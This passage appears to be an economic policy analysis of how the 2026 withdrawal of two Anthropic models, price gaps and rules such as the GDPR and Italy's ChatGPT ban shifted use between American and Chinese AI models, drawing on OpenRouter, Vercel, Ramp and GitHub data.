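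That jump did not last. American chatbots had about 93% of visits in August 2025, leaving at most 7% for Chinese ones. Shares varied widely by country. Chinese models passed 10% of the market in 30 countries and reached 20% in 11, with the largest gains in developing countries and those with close ties to China. The study predates the strong Chinese models of 2026, and it counts only visits to chatbot websites, so it misses people who use Chinese models inside other companies' apps.

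Scientists are a third group, and their choices are unusually easy to trace because they name their models in print. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that used a language model for research between January 2023 and June 2026. Dunivin trained classifiers to exclude papers that only mentioned a model, along with statements disclosing AI help with the writing. Papers that relied on a single family of models are the most informative, because researchers who compare many models routinely include Chinese ones.

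OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% of these single-family papers in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's Qwen rose to 22%, while Meta's Llama fell from 12% in 2025 to 8.6%. Open-weight models together reached 44%, and Chinese families made up about three-fifths of that.

Researchers in China account for much of the change. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of 2026 papers with a Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Papers with no visible link to China used other open models about twice as often as Chinese ones. Research takes months to publish, so these papers reflect choices scientists made well before the summer of 2026.

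Download counts look more favourable to China. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year, according to a November 2026 congressional report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But a download for a brief experiment counts the same as one for a system that may serve millions of people for years.

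### Three American companies

That report came from an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, whose chairmen obtained documents and briefings from three companies.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Airbnb reportedly chose Qwen over American models because it was cheaper and faster, according to MeriTalk.

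Anysphere makes Cursor, a popular coding tool. It built Composer 2, the main model it sells under its own name, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A count based on products would treat Cursor's customers as users of an American product, even when they use a model built on a Chinese one.

Engineers at DoorDash, the food delivery company, had downloaded or tested models from six or more Chinese firms, according to IANS. DoorDash had made "non-trivial" use of 25 Chinese model families, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run, so it may have spent as little as $125,000 in total. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. It could replace most of the others almost immediately.

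Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese models themselves, and neither had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Their use wouldn't appear in any developer's sales figures, and it may not appear in OpenRouter's data.

The committees picked companies already known or suspected to use Chinese models and described the three as "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the cases can't show how common the practice is. They do show that Airbnb and Anysphere adopted Chinese models before the June order, because the committees wrote to both companies in April 2026.

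### Price

OpenRouter's data specialist Justin Summerville told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some companies say they are switching for this reason. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was moving to Chinese models to cut costs.

The size of the gap depends on the models compared. Taboga lists the prices of six models from mid-2026 and the cost of running each on the same set of tests. The test cost is more useful because some models use far more tokens than others to reach an answer.

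| Model | Country | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | US | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

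GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, cost 79% less to test than GPT-5.6 Sol and 87% less than Claude Fable 5, which fits Summerville's range. Kimi K3 cost only 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol. The cheapest model on the list was Grok 4.5, which is American, so a customer who cared only about price could have switched to it instead of a Chinese model.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that price had little to do with use. Across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. If that relationship held for larger price differences, a model that cost 90% less would get only about 14% more use, far too little to explain the rise in Chinese models' share from 4.5% to 58%.

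Both findings can be right, because the 2025 study compared different models. Expensive models tend to be better, and their quality hides the effect of price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and still handled more tokens. This shows that people will pay for a better model, but not what they would do if a cheaper one became nearly as good. Lisk's estimate comes closer to answering that question because it follows price changes for the same products. In that estimate, a 10% price rise went with about 8% less use.

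The nearly flat relationship also averages over very different customers. In the 2025 data, customers used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic for demanding work at high prices, and cheap open models for routine work in bulk. A tenfold difference in price matters a great deal to a company that processes a million support messages, but a programmer whose model saves an hour of work may barely notice it. When routine work grows much faster than other work, the cheap models' share of tokens rises sharply even if no programmer changes model.

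The 2025 data also end in November, before the steepest rise. Aubakirova and colleagues expected users to become more sensitive to price as the quality of the models converged, and later figures suggest they did. EconoTimes reports that a 1% fall in price went with a 5.5% rise in use in the second quarter of 2026. The corresponding rise had dropped to 1.2% by mid-November 2025. Neither number is a clean estimate of price sensitivity. Agents would have increased the number of tokens even at constant prices, and part of the fall in average price came from users switching to cheaper models.

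Price also helps explain why chatbot users behaved so differently from companies. Wang and Siler-Evans estimate that Chinese models cost a sixth to a quarter as much as their American rivals. That difference shows up in the monthly bills of companies that pay by the token, but most chatbot users have free versions.

A customer who has not switched models over a price gap of 60% or more will probably not switch over a compliance cost of 1% or 2%. American developers can also narrow the gap. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% and that Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Price cuts like these would lower the baseline use of Chinese models, while a strong Chinese release would raise it.

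### Quality

A low price wins customers only if the model can do the work. In July 2026, experts told Michigan Public that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind American ones. Kimi K3, released the next day, ranked third on a widely used index of model ability, tied with Claude Opus 4.8 and behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was the slowest of the six models in Taboga's comparison, producing text at less than half the speed of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

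DoorDash's research lab posted that both Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 had outperformed the Anthropic models it used before, at lower cost, according to Quartz (2026). The company gave Kimi the lower-level work. This arrangement is common, so adopting a Chinese model often doesn't mean dropping an American one.

The most heavily used Chinese models are usually not the best ones. The three most used models on OpenRouter in early October, all Chinese, were DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash. "Flash" is a common label for a developer's lighter and cheaper model. Z.ai announced its model in August at $0.15 per million input tokens, a twentieth of the price of Kimi K3. Most of the usage seems to come from work for which a light model is good enough. An order withdrawing the strongest American model would affect different customers, who were paying more for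 quality and would find fewer Chinese models that match it.

### Freedom to adapt

Airbnb and Anysphere both took a model's weights, changed them for their own purposes and ran the result as part of their own service, which is difficult to do with a closed model. Chinese developers dominate the supply of models suitable for this kind of use. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the independent ranking that the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models. In their letter to DoorDash, the committees conceded that companies may choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower cost and "greater customization" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

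American open models lost this ground without any limit on publishing weights. A new limit could still have a high leakage rate, but it would affect fewer users than when Llama was the obvious choice. It would affect the researchers without ties to China in Dunivin's study more, since they still use more open models from elsewhere than from China.

### Independence from one supplier

Companies may also want a model that no supplier can take away or make more expensive, though there is less evidence for this motive than for the others. DoorDash may use 25 model families to avoid relying on any one supplier, but its engineers could equally have been trying whatever was new. A company that wants independence could also choose an American open model, so this motive explains the choice of open weights better than the choice of Chinese models.

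Chinese developers also do not guarantee that their models will stay open. The committees' chairmen note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company can keep the models it has already downloaded, but it cannot be sure of getting the next version.

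A sudden withdrawal of American models would strengthen the wish for independence more than any of the other motives. Companies were already turning to Chinese models for their price and quality in the spring of 2026, when they still had little reason to fear that the US government would cut off access to American ones.

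## What happened when two leading US models were withdrawn in June 2026?

The closest thing to a direct test of the argument came in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models three days after releasing them. The models were unavailable for 19 days. Chinese models gained traffic in those weeks, but their traffic had already been growing for months, and a strong new Chinese model came out four days after the order.

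### The order and its reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was sold to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Late on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff, from using either model.

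The order restricted only foreign users, so Americans could legally have kept using the models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish who their users are. With such controls in place, a future order could affect only foreign customers.

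The government cited national security. According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against helping with hacking. Anthropic replied that the method exposed no capabilities that weaker models on the market, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, didn't already have. If that is right, the order did little to hinder attackers willing to use a substitute, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

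The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers could use Fable again from 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the intervening weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Mythos returned in stages, starting with a set of American organisations on 26 June.

When Fable returned, it had a stricter filter that redirected a larger number of harmless coding requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable, and after a short period they would have to pay for it separately. Anthropic postponed that deadline more than once.

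That summer the government also asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to vetted partners at first, DW reported. The wider release came in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected publicly but complied. So for part of the time that Fable was unavailable, customers could not switch to GPT-5.6, the closest American replacement, which should have raised the leakage rate. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout.

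### Who gained on OpenRouter

*Quantitative Analysis*, an article written just after Fable's return, is the most detailed attempt to trace the users who left. It gives each developer's weekly share of the prompt tokens (the text that customers send in) on OpenRouter. The last two rows and the last column below are calculated from its table.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June | Change since 9–15 June (points) |
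|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
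| Five Chinese developers together | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% | −1.8 |
| Everyone not listed | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 4.8% | +4.7 |

Between the week of Fable's release and the end of the month, Anthropic's share fell 3.1 percentage points, while Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) gained 6.7 with its GLM models. The article concludes that GLM took Anthropic's share, but GLM could have won its entire gain from other Chinese developers. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent together lost 9.3 points, and the combined share of the five Chinese developers fell from 67.6% to 65.8%.

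Anthropic's volume fell proportionally less than its share, because the platform was growing. Volume fell by about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in Fable's release week to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. That was still about a fifth more than in the week before Fable came out.

The table understates GLM's share in early June and in the week of 16 June, apparently because it leaves out an older model, GLM-5.1. It puts GLM at zero in early June, but the article's own daily figures show GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens a day, more than 1% of the platform's total. For the week of 16 June, the table gives GLM 4.7%, but GLM's traffic on just five of the seven days adds up to 6% of the platform's total. The newer GLM-5.2 accounts for almost exactly 4.7% by itself. With both models counted, GLM gained about six percentage points instead of 6.7.

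A cut-off probably caused the error. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), which charts the same kind of data, shows only the nine largest developers and groups the rest together. A similar rule would explain why developers outside the table appear to have almost no traffic in the first two weeks, even though the platform has more than 400 models.

The other flaw is that the table doesn't identify those unlisted developers, whose share rose from 0.1% to 4.8%. Some may be Chinese, since Moonshot and Alibaba are missing from the table. If all of them were Chinese, the Chinese total rose by three points, and if none were, it fell by about two. The table therefore doesn't show whether Chinese models gained or lost share after the order.

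Anyone with an OpenRouter account could settle that point with the public dataset described in OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models*. The dataset covers the 50 most-used models each day and has one more row for all the others.

GLM's surge in traffic began when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order of 12 June. In between, when customers had lost Fable and Z.ai had nothing new to offer, GLM's daily traffic fell, to 42 billion tokens on the Saturday, 36 billion on the Sunday and 50 billion on the Monday. It jumped to 262 billion on the Tuesday, the day of the announcement, and to 600 billion on the Wednesday. This evidence is limited, because a weekend and a Monday are a short window and GLM-5.1 was a weak replacement for Fable.

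### What else happened that month

GLM-5.2 would have drawn customers even without the withdrawals. Z.ai released it under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, and priced it at a small fraction of what Anthropic charges for its models. Popular coding tools added it on the day it came out. It also competed more with Opus 4.8, which customers could still buy, than with Fable.

Fable had been on sale for only three days. Vercel, an American cloud company, runs a service that passes requests from its customers' software to AI models. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows that Fable reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, or about 18% of the two models' combined requests. If Fable had the same share of Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter, it carried less than 4% of that platform's tokens.

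In the invented market of 100 users, the leakage rate was 33% when the users who left spread across the remaining models in proportion to market share. Applied to Fable, that rate would move a little over one percentage point of OpenRouter's tokens to Chinese models. A shift of that size would be hard to see, since DeepSeek's share fell by more than four points from the first week of June to the second for reasons that had little to do with Fable.

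The estimated leakage rate depends heavily on the baseline. If, without the order, every developer would have kept its volume from the week of 9 June, then Anthropic lost about 0.3 trillion tokens a week and the five Chinese developers gained about 1.5 trillion, for a leakage rate of more than 400%. If every developer would instead have kept its share of a growing platform, then Anthropic lost about a trillion tokens and the Chinese developers also lost 0.6 trillion, so the leakage rate is negative.

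KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* comes close to the first of these baselines. It reports that use of Chinese models on OpenRouter reached 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June, and that the restrictions led more companies to adopt them. But the rise was well under way before the order, and the total includes growth caused by agents and GLM-5.2 as well as any growth the order caused.

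A sound estimate would track individual customers, comparing those who used Fable between 9 and 12 June with similar customers who used Opus 4.8 and never tried Fable. It would measure how far each group then moved to Chinese models. GLM-5.2 came out for both groups on the same day, so its effect should largely cancel out. If Chinese models gained 12 points among Fable's users and nine among the others, the order would account for the three-point difference. Dividing that extra use by the Fable use the first group lost would give the leakage rate.

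That design would miss any damage to trust, since the order may also have alarmed customers who had never used Fable. Comparing foreign customers with American ones would capture some of that damage, because foreign customers had more reason to expect another cut-off.

The estimate would also need to include people who buy from Anthropic directly. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) would not include a subscriber who lost Fable in Anthropic's own app and carried on with Opus 4.8 there.

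### Where the money went

Shares of spending changed much less than shares of tokens. On Vercel's service, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, about where it had been in April, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. All other developers, American and Chinese, together gained a little over one point. OpenAI's share of tokens fell in the same month, so its customers were sending it a smaller share of the text but more expensive work. This is consistent with some of Fable's users moving to OpenAI's better models, though Anthropic's share may simply have been unusually high in May.

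By July Anthropic was back at 65%, according to the following month's edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026).

Ramp also tracks how many American businesses pay each developer. The number paying Anthropic rose in June, the month of the withdrawal (Ramp, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 2026), and kept rising in July (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and August (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*).

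| Measure | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of spending through Vercel | 61% | 65% | 61% | 65% | – |
| Share of businesses paying Anthropic (Ramp) | – | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% | 43.8% |

Ramp's measure is coarse. It still counts a business as a customer if it halved its Anthropic spending, or if it paid on 1 June and left on the 13th. But it does rule out a mass departure. Ramp treats businesses that use model-serving platforms as a stand-in for users of open and Chinese models, and 93.2% of the businesses that used those platforms in June were also paying Anthropic.

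Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), which draws on another company's card payments, says that Anthropic "retook" the lead in AI spending from OpenAI in July. OpenAI must therefore have led earlier, probably in June.

The withdrawal cost Anthropic money. Hammond (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that the company's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's action, and then recovered. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Anthropic's lost growth helped China only if Chinese companies picked up the business, and the spending data suggest that OpenAI picked up more of it.

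Fable's sales were weak after its return. In its first month back, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of their spending on the company's models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at about half the price, made up 25% of the tokens those businesses bought from OpenAI. The order doesn't explain Fable's weak sales well, because customers were free to come back. Ramp attributes them to price, and its economist, Ara Kharazian, also told the Financial Times that data retention rules had discouraged buyers. Anthropic had said on 12 June that it was keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days to detect misuse, and that this policy was losing it goodwill.

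The July figures are also confounded, because GPT-5.6 went on general sale that month. Willison (2026) described GPT-5.6 Sol as clearly in the same class as Fable, and saw its arrival as one reason Anthropic kept extending subscribers' access. Comparing July with May would therefore combine the lasting effect of the order with the effect of a strong American rival.

### The withdrawal as an experiment on programmers

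How hard users look for a replacement depends on how much they have lost. Hua (2026) measured that loss for programmers in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. The government chose the withdrawal dates without regard to programmers' plans, so Hua could compare the same people with and without Fable.

The data come from GitHub, where programmers propose changes to a project in "pull requests" and someone then accepts ("merges") or rejects them. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can record which model helped with a change. Hua found 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable during its first three days on sale. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 that summer and whose pull requests never named Fable.

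The main outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua calculated how much higher this share was in the Fable group when Fable was available, before and after the withdrawal, than when it was unavailable. Hua then subtracted the corresponding difference in the comparison group to remove the effect of anything that affected all Claude users at once, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

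Access to Fable raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect may be zero. An increase of 1.4 points would mean one extra merged change in about 70. Fable had scored nearly 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on a standard test of programming ability, but that advantage barely appeared in finished work.

The result also held in ordinary upgrades to Anthropic's models. Across five upgrades in 2026, the merge rate of developers who moved to the new model changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The comparison is weaker because these developers chose to upgrade, but with 1,208 of them, the estimate is much more precise.

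The merge rate is an imperfect outcome measure. About 93% of the Fable group's pull requests were being merged before Fable existed, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua checked by hand or by record, programmers had merged their own changes in 95% of cases. A merge therefore indicates that the programmer considered the job finished, but it is weak evidence of the code's quality or the hours it took.

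What the Fable group did during the withdrawal bears more directly on foreign models:

| Period | Share of pull requests naming Fable |
|---|---|
| Fable's first three days on sale | 82.3% |
| During the withdrawal | 0.9% |
| 2–15 July, after its return | 26.9% |

During the withdrawal, 74.6% of the group's pull requests listed Opus 4.8. Most of these developers took the next model down from the same company, much as Kim found when AI companies retired their old models. This sample can't show how many went elsewhere, because it includes only work done with Claude. A developer who had moved everything to GLM-5.2 would no longer appear in it.

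Hua's count of all the group's pull requests, with or without Claude's help, partly fills that gap. The developers averaged 4.8 each per day before the release, 5.0 during the withdrawal and 5.2 afterwards, so they didn't slow down, though the count doesn't show which tools they were using.

Programmers who got as much done with Opus 4.8, which the order left on sale, had little reason to try a Chinese model. Fable had also been available for only three days, which is too short for anyone to build a product around it. If Anthropic had withdrawn it after a year, some customers would have depended on abilities that Opus 4.8 lacked. The security teams that used Mythos may already have depended on such abilities, but Hua's data don't cover them.

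The low figure after Fable's return is harder to interpret. Three-quarters of the group's work stayed with other models, which suggests that the group had not missed Fable much. But Fable blocked more coding requests than before and came with a usage cap, and Anthropic had released another model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the day the government lifted the controls.

### Doubts that outlasted the order

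Customers can keep buying American models and still change their plans because of the June withdrawals. Forrester's *Total Recall* advised companies to add the sudden loss of a model to their lists of business risks, prepare to route work among several models, and ask whether their software suppliers had tested their own fallbacks. The Korean outlet Digital Today, drawing on a CNBC report, described growing calls among corporate clients to depend less on closed models from a single supplier.

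Companies that want a fallback do not have to choose a Chinese model. A company worried that Anthropic might lose a model could sign a second contract with OpenAI, but that gives little protection if the government limits both companies' newest models, as it did within weeks. A downloaded open-weight model, American or Chinese, gives more protection.

Traffic data are a poor guide to how companies responded to the withdrawals. A company that installs a Chinese model as a backup and tests it once a month uses hardly any tokens until it needs the model. In Vercel's figures, the number of customers trying GLM-5.2 grew far faster than the number of tokens they sent it, which hints at this kind of backup use. But those customers could equally have been trying a new, cheap model for reasons unrelated to US policy.

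Buyers' stated plans are better evidence, and the available evidence suggests that most were in no hurry to switch. In July 2026 Germany's ifo Institute surveyed 5,600 firms about their dependence on American digital services. European Cloud (2026) reports that the overwhelming majority depended on them, that most did not see the risk as urgent, and that many had no plans to reduce it. These firms were foreign customers, the group the order had named, and they answered within weeks of the withdrawal. However, the survey covered digital services in general, and a firm that saw no way to replace its American cloud provider might still find it easy to replace an American chatbot. Governments, which can plan further ahead than most firms, reacted more strongly.

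By late August, analysts and investors were telling the Financial Times that political uncertainty had become a secondary factor in customers' choice of model, behind price and performance. The government had backed down after less than three weeks that summer, but it kept the power it had used. Fortune (2026) wrote in early July that officials still seemed to be inventing opaque rules for the strongest models as they went along. The government was reportedly working with the laboratories on voluntary standards that would make its decisions easier to predict.

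## Do domestic rules change which products people adopt?

Fable was off sale for only 19 days, which is too short to show how customers adjust to a lasting rule. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data, has been in effect since May 2018, and economists have measured how websites, app developers and ordinary firms responded.

The GDPR regulates the domestic market. It binds both European companies and foreign companies that serve people in the EU, so a European business could not avoid it by switching to a foreign supplier. American suppliers still fared best.

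### Websites kept Google

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell their advertising space, count their visitors or host their videos. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors directly, so anyone who loads a page can see which ones the site uses. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 popular sites this way through 2018, connecting through a French address so the sites would treat them as European visitors.

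One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors. About three-quarters of that drop came within two days of the deadline, so the law very probably caused it. Small vendors lost the most, and market concentration rose 17%, from 146 to 171, on a standard index that adds up the squares of all the vendors' percentage market shares. The index is close to zero when a market has many small vendors and 10,000 when one vendor has the whole market.

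Concentration rose in each of the four largest categories. The last column below covers sites that used both the leading vendor and a rival before the law and then dropped one.

| Category | Fall in vendors per site | Rise in concentration | Sites that kept the leading vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 24.1% | 25.3% | 98.9% (Google) |
| Hosting | 9.7% | 2.3% | 74.3% (Google) |
| Audience measurement | 10.9% | 5.8% | 93.5% (Google) |
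| Social media | 11.5% | 3.8% | 87.2% (Facebook) |

Large vendors' share rose even though no site had to move to them. In advertising, the average number of vendors per site fell from 4.39 to 3.33, while the two largest vendors' share of all site-vendor links rose from 18.7% to 21.7%. Those figures imply that the two largest lost about 12% of their links and the others lost about 27%. Market share alone would make the largest vendors' smaller loss look like a gain, and token shares on OpenRouter could be misread in the same way.

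Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites preferred large vendors because these vendors offered a better product or looked legally safer. Concentration rose almost as much on sites without a consent tool (16.5%) as on sites with one (19.8%), which counts against the theory that consent pop-ups caused the increase by favouring names that visitors recognise.

If customers respond to a new AI rule by keeping the supplier that looks safest, a rule that binds every model offered in the United States would probably help OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and hurt smaller developers, including Chinese ones. A similar rule in Europe would probably help the same three companies, which are foreign there. This reasoning is weaker for companies that run downloaded weights on their own servers, because they must handle compliance themselves whoever made the model.

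The effect on websites was mostly short-lived. By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration were back to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was 6.3% higher. The recovery is hard to interpret because vendor use had been growing for years and might have been higher still without the law. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, and sites may have relaxed their compliance once they noticed.

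### Fewer apps and less data

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect. It studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Using a model of the app market, it estimated that the law would cut app use by about a third in the long run.

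Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google's own policies probably explained most of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and in 2018 it removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in the store's ten-year history. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, about eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, whose developers were subject to the same law, shrank only gradually, by about 8% before that date and 10% over the following quarters.

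Janßen and colleagues had ruled out Google's policy changes as an explanation because the timing did not fit, but according to the Oxford response they overlooked this purge. The comparison with Apple is persuasive, because a law that removed a third of the apps from one store should have had a visible effect on the other. The true effect is probably well below a third, though only Google's removal records could show how far below.

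Evidence from ordinary firms is stronger because it has a proper comparison group. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares firms operating only in the EU with similar firms operating only in the United States, using seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored about 26% less data than the American firms and did about 15% less computing.

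The EU firms responded to the law mainly by using cloud services less, and they do not seem to have moved their data to another provider. The results were similar when the study left out firms that used more than one cloud company, and for start-ups, which rarely have their own servers.

The study estimates that the GDPR made data 22% more expensive to use. But data is a small part of what most firms spend, so total production costs rose by only 0.08% in manufacturing, 0.16% in services and 0.62% in software. This comes to about €18 billion a year across the industries studied, with smaller increases for larger firms. If a rule raised AI prices by 0.6%, Lisk's estimate of how customers respond to prices implies that use would fall by only about 0.5%. The GDPR study leaves out multinational companies, any harm to innovation and the benefits of privacy.

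### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban ended late that month, after OpenAI responded to the authority's objections. The ban is the clearest early test of what happens when a government removes an AI product, because it came suddenly and neighbouring countries kept access.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses the public GitHub activity of more than 36,000 people to compare software developers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain. It compares the first four working days of the ban with the same days one week earlier, using difference-in-differences, as Hua's study of Fable does.

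The ChatGPT ban had no clear overall effect on how much the Italian developers produced. About 23% of them had some output on a typical day, and the estimated effect of the ban on that figure was +0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. Less experienced developers, defined as those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became 1.9 points more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced developers became slightly less likely to resolve reported problems.

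One possible reason is that ChatGPT's answers in 2023 were often wrong in ways beginners could not spot, so they lost time repairing bad code. If so, the result is weak evidence about the effect of banning a 2026 model. The result also depends on how output is measured. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. That figure counted only software releases, which fewer than 3% of developers made on any given day, and only developers who listed an employer or other organisation. The later version, which covers more developers and uses broader measures of output, replaces it.

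Italian developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant powered by OpenAI, as a substitute because the ban did not cover it. The study did not track how many people switched to it. It found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and in use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. So at least some Italians responded to the ban by trying to reach the banned product.

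Studies of a ban also underestimate its harm when some people get around it. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian ban, points out that the Italian group mixes people who lost ChatGPT with people who kept it. If half of the previous users regained access, the measured effect would be about half the true effect of losing it. Nobody knows the real proportion, since the search data cover all Italian internet users and many employers forbid VPNs on work computers.

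A VPN helps only if the supplier still offers the product somewhere. It would not have helped Fable's customers in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched the model off everywhere. It might help if a future order covered only foreign customers and the developer checked only their location.

ChatGPT was foreign to Italy, so Italy's ban on it could not have moved anyone from a domestic model to a foreign one. Italy later blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek as well, and the same kind of comparison could show whether its users switched to American services or kept using it through a VPN.

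### Models and features withheld from Europe

AI companies sometimes hold products back from Europe even without a ban. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the AI policy research centre GovAI examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

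Regulation seems to have been the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. GovAI inferred the causes from public sources and calls the attribution tentative, and a company that blames a regulator may have other, undisclosed reasons. Data protection law mattered most, especially where a company wanted to train on personal data, and products that handle images, sound or video faced more obstacles than text models. For example, OpenAI launched ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in the UK in October 2024 but not in the EU, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024).

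The UK and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes this to tougher EU enforcement and to regulators taking longer to explain how the law applies to language models. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, similarly blames contradictory interpretations by member states rather than the GDPR itself. If they are right, officials could reduce delays by changing how they apply the law, without weakening it.

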